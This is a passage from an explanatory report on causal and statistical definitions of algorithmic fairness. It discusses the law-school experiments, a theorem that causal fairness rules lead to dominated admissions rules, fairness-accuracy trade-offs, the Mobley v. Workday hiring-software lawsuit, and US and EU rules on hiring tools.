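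The loss of accuracy also depends on the method. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) compares methods on the Black and white students in these data. Its new method had an error of 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K. Another method had about the same error as the new one, 1.052, but left roughly ten times as much unfairness.

Like the hiring model that omits sex, the unaware predictor is still affected by the attribute it leaves out, so it is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them. Adding race to a linear model removes the overcharge, so a counterfactually fair rule may need to use race.

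Kusner and colleagues tested the two ordinary predictors on artificial students generated by their own causal model, so the test depends on the model being right. They call the untestable parts of such a model "conjectures". Changing a student's race shifted the predictions, but changing their sex made little difference because the estimated effects of sex on grades and LSAT scores were small.

A fair prediction also does not change the applicant's real prospects. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) reports that, on the law-school data, an ordinary counterfactually fair predictor left the gap in students' later outcomes about as large as an unfair predictor did. A student admitted on an adjusted score may therefore still struggle for the same reasons as before.

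Silva (2024), who helped to develop counterfactual fairness, takes this objection seriously in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva replies that institutions should bear more of the burden when such students fail, for instance by letting them move quickly to a programme that suits them better.

### Does it amount to statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that causal modeling adds very little to demographic parity, which is another name for statistical parity. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies statistical parity if the unrecorded factors it relies on are unrelated to race. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same for Berkeley if there are no hidden confounders. The 14-point gap would therefore count against Berkeley under counterfactual fairness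 even if every department had treated women and men identically.

The reverse claim, that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies statistical parity counterfactually fair, is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter argue for it by defining the original predictor's prediction as the unrecorded factor. This factor is unrelated to race, so a new predictor that repeats it does not change when race does.

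Silva objects that a factor defined in this way is a mathematical construct and need not correspond to anything about the applicant. Suppose a law school satisfies statistical parity by admitting the top-scoring half of its Black applicants and the top-scoring half of its white applicants. The rule is counterfactually fair if everyone admitted would also have scored in the top half of the other group had their race been different. But race may affect people in different ways, and perhaps only 60% of those admitted would have done so. The school would then have rejected the other 40% had their race been different. The records would be the same in both cases, because nobody takes the test as a member of both races. Even an experiment that assigned race at random could not distinguish the two cases.

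Counterfactual fairness also does not always imply statistical parity. In the opening example, 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 were born in the city, and group membership did not influence where people were born. A bank that lent only to people born in the city would approve 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. It would still satisfy counterfactual fairness, because changing an applicant's group would not change their birthplace.

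Silva is right that the definitions differ. Rosenblatt and Witter get their result by choosing a causal model to suit the predictor, whereas a counterfactual claim is supposed to be about the real applicant. But when there are no confounders, counterfactual fairness adds to statistical parity only a condition that cannot be checked with any data, which is an awkward basis for a rule that a university might have to defend.

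Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law-school experiment with two simple methods of their own. One measures how far each of the full model's predictions lies above or below the average for the applicant's race and sex, then moves it to the corresponding position in the whole population. This method satisfied statistical parity with an error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for their version of Fair K and 0.881 for the full model. Their version of Fair Add had a smaller error, 0.908, but clearly failed statistical parity. This suggests Fair Add's causal model was wrong, because the adjusted scores should have been unrelated to race.

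The simple methods also keep applicants of the same race and sex in the full model's order. The counterfactually fair methods drastically reordered a sample of 40 Black men, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider a reason to distrust those methods. Silva replies that predictors using different information will rank applicants differently when grades are this hard to predict. The full model's ranking matches the students' real grades poorly, so there is little reason to preserve it.

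### Rules that every decision-maker would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues examine what happens when a college chooses the best admissions rule that satisfies a causal definition of fairness. In their model, race affects applicants' educational opportunities, opportunities affect preparation for college, and both opportunities and preparation affect test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score, and has places for half the applicants. Whether applicants graduate depends on their preparation and on whether the college admits them.

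The college values graduation, and it may also value admitting people from a target group that has had fewer opportunities. The value of admitting an applicant is

P(graduates if admitted | race, score) + λ × (1 for the target group, 0 for others)

where λ is zero or more and differs between decision-makers. At λ = 0.25, an applicant from the target group with a 50% chance of graduating is worth as much as another applicant with a 75% chance.

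A rule is strongly Pareto dominated if some other affordable rule is better in the eyes of every one of these decision-makers, whatever their λ. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 places. High scorers graduate 80% of the time and low scorers 40%:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | 20 | 40 |
| Other applicants | 80 | 60 |

If the college draws lots, it can expect to admit 30 people from the target group and produce 60 graduates. It could instead admit all 20 high scorers and 15 low scorers from the target group, along with 65 high scorers from the rest. That would give it 35 people from the target group and 74 graduates. The lottery is strongly Pareto dominated, because someone who cares only about graduation and someone who cares a great deal about diversity would both prefer the second rule.

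Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causal definitions of fairness almost always lead to dominated rules. They first show that an undominated rule must admit the applicants with the highest value within each race. Otherwise, the college could replace an admitted applicant with a rejected one of the same race and higher value, which everybody would prefer. The designer can therefore choose only a cut-off for each race. With two races and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other.

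A fairness definition usually imposes more conditions than this single choice can satisfy. For example, equal counterfactual error rates, from the section on bail, would require the college to admit the same share of each race among people who would graduate if admitted, and also among people who would not. The designer can set the cut-offs to meet the first condition, but the second will then hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the mix of applicants would break it. Principal fairness and path-specific fairness also impose several conditions. "Almost always" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions are as rare as a dart landing on the exact centre of a board.

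### How counterfactual fairness becomes a lottery

The result can be much worse for counterfactual fairness. In the example with 200 applicants, the college must choose four admission chances, one for each combination of race and score. Suppose every applicant might have had either score if their race had been different. Counterfactual fairness then requires each chance to equal a weighted average of the two chances for the other race.

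The highest of the four chances is an average of two numbers that are no higher, so both must equal it. The remaining chance is an average of the same two numbers, so it equals them too. Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, whatever their score. If the college also recorded applicants' ages, and race had no influence on age, it could choose people by age but still not by test score.

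Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the target group. Counterfactual fairness and a path-specific version of it both required a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission. The path-specific version forbids only the path from race through opportunities directly to the test score, and allows the path through preparation. Every other causal definition they tried also gave a dominated rule.

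Kusner and colleagues' fair predictors give different people different predictions, which seems to contradict this result. Fair Add avoids the lottery by assuming that race changes everybody's score by a fixed amount. If that were true, a college could satisfy counterfactual fairness exactly by setting the cut-offs for different races apart by that amount. Fair K would be fair if the school could observe knowledge, but the school has only an estimate based on race, grades and test scores. A high estimate is partly due to good luck in the exam. If an applicant with a high estimate might have had different luck in the counterfactual world, their estimate would on average have been lower there.

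The lottery in the simulation depends on a single term in the equation for test scores:

Score = 50 + 4 × opportunity + 4 × preparation + opportunity × preparation + noise

Belonging to the target group lowers opportunity by 1, which in turn lowers preparation by 1. If the test score did not include the product of opportunity and preparation, every applicant in the target group would have scored exactly 8 points more as a member of the other group. Cut-offs 8 points apart would then be counterfactually fair and would not be dominated. With the product, the gain averages 9 points but varies by applicant, mostly between about 5 and 14. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the exception for effects that are the same for everyone and argue, plausibly, that real effects of race on test scores vary.

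But insisting on exact fairness would then greatly reduce the number of graduates. Suppose the simulated college admitted the top-scoring half of each race. By a rough calculation from the published equations, only about 3% of applicants would have received a different decision if their race had been different. The college would have about 38,500 graduates, compared with 31,000 under the lottery, and the same number of students from the target group. This example is a good argument for the approximate versions of counterfactual fairness that some researchers have proposed, which allow small differences or rare exceptions.

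### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem is about designing rules, so it gives no reason to stop measuring causal effects in existing rules. If an auditor finds that race has a 10-point direct effect under a bank's rule, the finding does not require the bank to adopt any particular replacement. The bank could adopt a rule that everyone prefers to both the old one and a strictly fair one.

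Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary error-rate parity, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions. It arises from trying to satisfy exact equations while also getting the most value from a limited number of places. The theorem doesn't establish how much better the alternative is. A lottery wastes a lot of information, but another dominated rule might reduce the number of graduates by only one in a thousand.

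The theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants of the same race, even if they disagree about diversity. Many real disputes are about that ranking. In the simulation, a very well-prepared applicant (3 on the preparation scale) has a 95% chance of graduating if admitted and a 92% chance if rejected, because they could study elsewhere. For an applicant with a preparation of 0.25, the chances are 56% and 44%. The college's formula favours the first applicant. A decision-maker who cares about how much difference the college makes would favour the second, and might not accept that a rule the others prefer is better. Someone who believes that people have a right not to lose a place because of their race may also reject that rule, however many extra graduates it produces.

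The better alternatives generally use a separate cut-off for each race. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so American universities probably could not adopt such cut-offs openly. Counterfactually fair predictors have a similar legal problem, because they use race to adjust each applicant's scores. In the terms of the first section, this adjustment adds a direct effect of race to cancel the indirect one.

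Silva replies to such complaints that counterfactual fairness has a limited purpose, which is to select the information a prediction may use. The university can then pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it turns predictions into offers. Silva says that people who expect the definition alone to deliver Pareto optimality "have seriously misunderstood it". This reply fairly describes the law-school experiment, which predicts grades and makes no admissions decisions, but it leaves open whether the final decisions must be counterfactually fair. If they must be, the theorem applies to them, and if not, race can still affect who is admitted.

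Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop such constraints and include the value of diversity directly in the college's aims. They acknowledge that this is also difficult, because the college must find out what people value and estimate how its decisions change people's lives.

### The price of each path

A designer who wants to remove only some effects of race or sex needs to know how much removing each one reduces accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate this by training the most accurate predictor with a given effect and the most accurate one without it, then measuring the increase in error. They also record how much removing the effect narrows the gap between the groups.

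The invented hiring firm shows how the calculation works. Its managers' decisions had a direct effect of sex of 10 points and an indirect effect of 8 points through the qualification. The table gives the mean squared error of four scores that predict those decisions:

| Score | Gap between men and women | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sex and qualification | 18 points | 0.2010 |
| Direct effect removed by averaging | 8 points | 0.2035 |
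| Same score for everyone | 0 points | 0.2475 |
| Qualification judged relative to own sex | 0 points | 0.2091 |

Removing the direct effect causes a loss of 0.0025 and closes 10 points of the gap. To remove the indirect effect as well, a model that only adds up its inputs has to stop using the qualification, which causes a further loss of 0.0440 and closes only 8 points. Most of that further loss is unrelated to sex, because the firm also uses the qualification to distinguish among women and among men, and it loses this information too.

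The rule in the last row keeps the information and compares each applicant with others of the same sex, much as Rosenblatt and Witter's simple method does. It closes the whole gap with a loss of 0.0081. But it gives a qualified woman 0.69 and a qualified man 0.61, so it closes the gap by treating equally qualified people differently. The loss from removing the effect of sex therefore depends heavily on whether one effect is allowed to cancel another.

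The loss in accuracy from removing an effect can also depend on the order in which the effects are removed. Direct, indirect and spurious effects can be removed in six orders, and Plečko and Bareinboim average each effect's loss over all six. This average is a Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among several contributors.

They applied the method to the 2018 census data on US government employees, with the logarithm of salary as the outcome. Age, race and nationality are the confounders, and the mediators include family status, education and details of the job. Depending on the order, removing each effect changed the results as follows:

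| Effect of sex removed | Increase in error | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 to 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Indirect | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Spurious | 0.02 to 0.03 | −0.06 |

The gap in predicted log salary is 0.29, so the model predicts salaries about a third higher for men. Removing the direct effect eliminates about two-thirds of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the indirect effect reduces the gap by less and loses much more accuracy. Removing the spurious part also makes the predictions less accurate, and it widens the gap because differences in age, race and nationality slightly favour women in these data. In Plečko and Bareinboim's scenario, the government decides to remove only the direct effect.

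From this dataset and two others, on criminal risk and credit, they conclude that there is almost always a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They cite other researchers who found little or no trade-off, and explain that those studies often defined fairness as error-rate parity or calibration. A perfect predictor satisfies error-rate parity, and a calibrated score can be as accurate as the data allow, so meeting either standard need not reduce accuracy much.

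Such losses of accuracy could matter in court, since Plečko and Bareinboim report that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted them as support for a business necessity defence. But as with the hiring firm, the loss is measured against a recorded outcome that may itself be unfair. If women were underpaid, a model that stops predicting the underpayment becomes less accurate, but the government loses nothing it is entitled to.

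## The Workday lawsuit and the evidence courts ask for

A designer can choose which effects of race or sex to remove from a new rule, but a rejected job applicant who sues must prove that an existing rule broke the law, usually without seeing the model or its data. The best-known American lawsuit of this kind, *Mobley v. Workday*, has not reached trial, but its rulings and filings already cover much of what an applicant must prove.

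### The case so far

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. According to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

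Workday argued that it only sells software and that the employers make the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given its tools their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. By contrast, the seller of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40. Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

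In May 2025, the judge allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim if Workday's AI had scored or screened them but not recommended them (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). More than 15,000 have joined. In March 2026, she held that the federal age law lets applicants as well as employees bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive reported. She later refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

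On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of what Workday had challenged in the latest version of the complaint. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that claims under California law survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A disability claim also survived, which alleges that hiring tools can use signs of medical leave as a proxy for illness. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's race claim because the court had never given permission to add it.

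The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to certify the case as a class action, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). At the same hearing, Lin will consider Workday's request to split the age group into individual lawsuits.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. When Lin refused to dismiss the claims, she had to assume that the factual allegations were true, and the standard for the preliminary age ruling was almost as low. Workday agrees that its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports a result such as "strong" or "low", and that employers can switch it on or off. It denies that its tools reject anyone automatically and disputes that it trains them on employers' existing workforces.

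### Disparate treatment and the name-swap audit

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to reject someone "because of" race or sex. The age law uses the same words. Courts usually read them as requiring but-for causation, which means that the decision would have been different if the attribute had been. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". (Title VII also covers cases where race or sex was only a motivating factor, but it limits the remedies if the employer would have made the same decision anyway.)

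Accuracy has little bearing on whether a particular plaintiff was rejected because of race, and a gap in selection rates is only indirect evidence. A name-swap audit comes much closer, but it measures an average effect across résumés. Suppose a screener passes 40% of résumés under white-sounding names and 30% of the same résumés under Black-sounding names, and no résumé does worse under a white-sounding name. Of every 70 rejected applicants with Black-sounding names, 10 would have passed with a white-sounding name. The chance that a particular plaintiff is one of them is one in seven, which is below the more-likely-than-not standard that civil courts normally apply.

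An expert with access to the software can avoid this problem by rerunning the plaintiff's application. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) recommends "replay tests", in which an employer changes the race, gender or age indicator on past applications, keeps the qualifications the same and runs the model again. This works well if the application has such an indicator. Otherwise, the expert has to change clues to race, gender or age. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse and a graduation year of 1995. Replacing Morehouse with another college changes a qualification as well as a clue to his race. Changing 1995 to 2015 makes him look younger but puts five years of professional work before his degree, and deleting those years removes experience.

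Even a clear result might not prove intent. In 2024, Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred Mobley's race and age from his college, graduation year and work history. She still dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted to discriminate, and knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. Plečko and Bareinboim's match between disparate treatment and the direct effect is therefore incomplete. A language model's output can change with a person's name without anyone having intended it, and on Lin's reasoning an audit that found this would show causation but not intent. Mobley may ask to restore the claims if he finds evidence of intent.

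### The cause in a disparate impact claim

A plaintiff claiming disparate impact has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice causes the disparity. Showing a disparity requires a metric, usually a comparison of selection rates. Showing causation requires an estimate of the causal effect of the employer's practice, not of the applicant's race. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court called the causation element a "robust causality requirement" and said that it protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create.

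Let G be the difference between two groups' selection rates. The plaintiff then needs to estimate:

Effect of the practice on the gap = G(practice in use) − G(practice not in use)

This calculation changes what the employer does but not the applicants, whereas the total effect of race depends on changing the applicants' race.

The answers can be completely different. Suppose a screener, like the bank in the previous section, passes only people born in the city, who make up 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. Group membership has no effect on the decision, but if everyone would have moved forward without the screener, it causes a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups' pass rates. Kohler-Hausmann's doubt about whether race can be a cause matters less here, because an employer can switch off a screener.

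When a screener alone decides who moves forward, a plaintiff needs little evidence of causation beyond the pass rates. Workday says that recruiters make the decisions, so the plaintiffs also have to show that its scores changed what recruiters did. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday challenged the plaintiffs on this point in filings of 10 November 2026. Workday said that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also argued that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or no response, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

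Comparing employers with and without the feature is a sensible idea, but the declarations are a poor way to do it. Suppose these were the true interview rates:

| | Aged 40 and over | Under 40 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Feature on | 6% | 12% | 6 points |

If the two sets of employers were otherwise alike, the feature would add 4 points to the gap and reduce older applicants' interviews by two-fifths. An older applicant who sent 50 applications to each set would be rejected or hear nothing about 45 times from one and 47 times from the other, and would hardly notice the difference. To measure the effect, an expert would need the employers' records, including applicants' ages. The best comparison would probably be between the same employers' results before and after they switched the feature on, since employers that choose it may differ from those that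 don't.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting such data. Workday states that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained do not include it. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for tests meant to inform legal advice. Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday does not control those data. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data.

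Workday also objects that the age group includes people who were unqualified for the jobs. Lin replied in 2025 that a plaintiff does not have to be qualified to challenge a practice with a disparate impact. But if older people more often applied for jobs whose requirements they did not meet, a raw gap in recommendations would overstate the software's effect on qualified applicants.

### New York City's impact ratio

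New York City's Local Law 144 requires a simpler disparity metric. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must get an independent audit of it every year and publish a summary. For each group, the auditor calculates

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

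Two invented screeners show what the ratio can miss. Each receives applications from 200 men and 200 women.

Screener A passes everyone who has a certain certificate and nobody else. At this employer, 50% of the men and 30% of the women have it.

Screener B's employer attracts a different pool of applicants, in which 40% of the men and 60% of the women have the certificate. The screener passes 80% of the men and 70% of the women who have the certificate, and 30% of the men and 20% of the women who don't.

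| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women | Direct effect of sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | None |
| Screener B | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 10 points against women |

Screener A has a poor impact ratio although it treats women and men with the same certificate identically. Screener B has a perfect ratio because women's better qualifications cancel the penalty for being a woman. A replay test that changed only the applicant's sex would find no effect in Screener A and a penalty for women in Screener B. The impact ratio is useful evidence for the first element of a disparate impact claim, but an employer cannot use a ratio of 1.00 to rule out disparate treatment.

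The audit leaves out age, so it would also miss Plečko and Bareinboim's rule that favours young men over young women and older women over older men. It would not measure the disparity Mobley's collective alleges either.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Many people compare the result with 0.8, the threshold in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers that break the city's law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

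### Business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives

If the plaintiff proves that a practice causes a disparity, Title VII requires the employer to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Predictive accuracy matters most at this step, but the model has to predict job performance. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing staff which applicants are desirable. If so, high accuracy could mean only that the software recognises the kind of person an employer already hires. The invented hiring firm had the same problem. Evidence about performance is also limited by selective labels, since employers observe the performance only of people they hire.

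The age claim in *Mobley* has advanced furthest, but employers can defend against it more easily than against the race claim. Under the age law, an employer need only show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

Under Title VII, a plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. The evidence for this compares the accuracy and selection rates of two rules. For example, raising the threshold of the hiring firm's original model from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the gap between men's and women's selection rates from 60 points to 20 and increased accuracy from 63% to 71%. If the managers' decisions were a sound measure of performance, the higher threshold would be better on both counts. This comparison doesn't require estimating the effect of sex, but the improvement comes entirely from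 rejecting more men, without selecting any more women.

Such alternatives may be common. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, the legal scholar Pauline Kim and their colleagues argue that developers can usually build many models that perform about equally well but select different people. They would require companies to search for the less discriminatory ones. The colorectal cancer case is consistent with this, since adding race changed who was selected much more than it changed accuracy.

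However, Title VII limits the search by barring employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. That would probably rule out the separate thresholds that Hardt, Price and Srebro use to equalise error rates, and also a score like Fair Add, which subtracts the estimated effects of race and sex. Changing the inputs or the target for everyone is legally safer.

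### US policy in late 2026

The federal government no longer wants to bring disparate impact cases. In 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the AI guidance the EEOC had cited was later deleted. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs the EEOC to remove disparate impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

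In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into racial discrimination. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the department would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the disparity, and that an alternative would work equally well.

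The causal requirement is hard to apply as described. Screener A produces a 20-point gap because it requires a certificate and because fewer women have one. Removing either cause would eliminate the gap, so each is a but-for cause of all 20 points, and a court cannot assign the gap to the practice instead of the outside factor. The same was true of the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, which excluded more Black workers partly because of unequal schooling. On a strict reading of the department's requirement, the plaintiffs in *Griggs* might have lost.

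According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders have objected to the opinion, arguing that decades of Supreme Court decisions treat the two parts of Title VII as compatible and that the department relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring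 Regulations*.

Outsiders may soon have less data too. A rule the EEOC proposed in the Federal Register in July 2026 would end the workforce reports known as EEO-1 to EEO-6. The EEO-1 breaks down a company's staff by race, sex and type of job. Beeler ordered Workday to give its own EEO-1 reports to the plaintiffs because Workday uses the same AI tools when it hires.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue under it. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. State law may matter more as federal agencies withdraw. Mills reports, for example, that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

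### The EU's rules for hiring systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring software whether or not anyone sues. It classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine the training and testing data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They must also state each system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them.

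Those duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, with December 2027 as the latest start date for hiring systems.

The Act does not specify whether providers must use predictive or causal tests, so a provider could examine its data for bias with selection rates, error rates or a causal graph. It also lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a provider could not calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity or the direct effect of ethnicity.

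### Lawyers for and against causal methods

The legal scholar James Greiner made an early case for causal methods in *Causal Inference in Civil Rights Litigation* (2008). Experts in discrimination cases usually rely on regression, which Greiner argues gives them too much freedom to choose controls that produce the result their side wants. He proposes that they define the cause as the decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex, and control only for facts already settled when that perception occurs. This rule would have prevented one of the errors described in the section on mortgages. The bank's staff graded applicants after seeing their race, so under this rule an expert could not control for the grade.

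Robin Dembroff and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (2022) that the but-for test cannot do what courts expect of it. In *Bostock*, for example, an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman who was also attracted to men. The employer would have kept her, so changing his sex changed the outcome. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito compared him with a woman attracted to women. An employer hostile to all gay people would have fired her too, so changing his sex did not change the outcome. The results differ because the majority held attraction to men constant, while Alito held attraction to the same sex constant.

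This is a strong objection to the idea that causal analysis can replace legal judgement. An expert can calculate either comparison, but a judge has to decide which one the statute requires, just as somebody had to decide whether the choice of department at Berkeley was legitimate. Once a court has made that decision, the objection is a weaker argument against using causal methods. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs could answer whether Workday's scores changed recruiters' decisions without settling what race or age is, because that is a factual question about the software.
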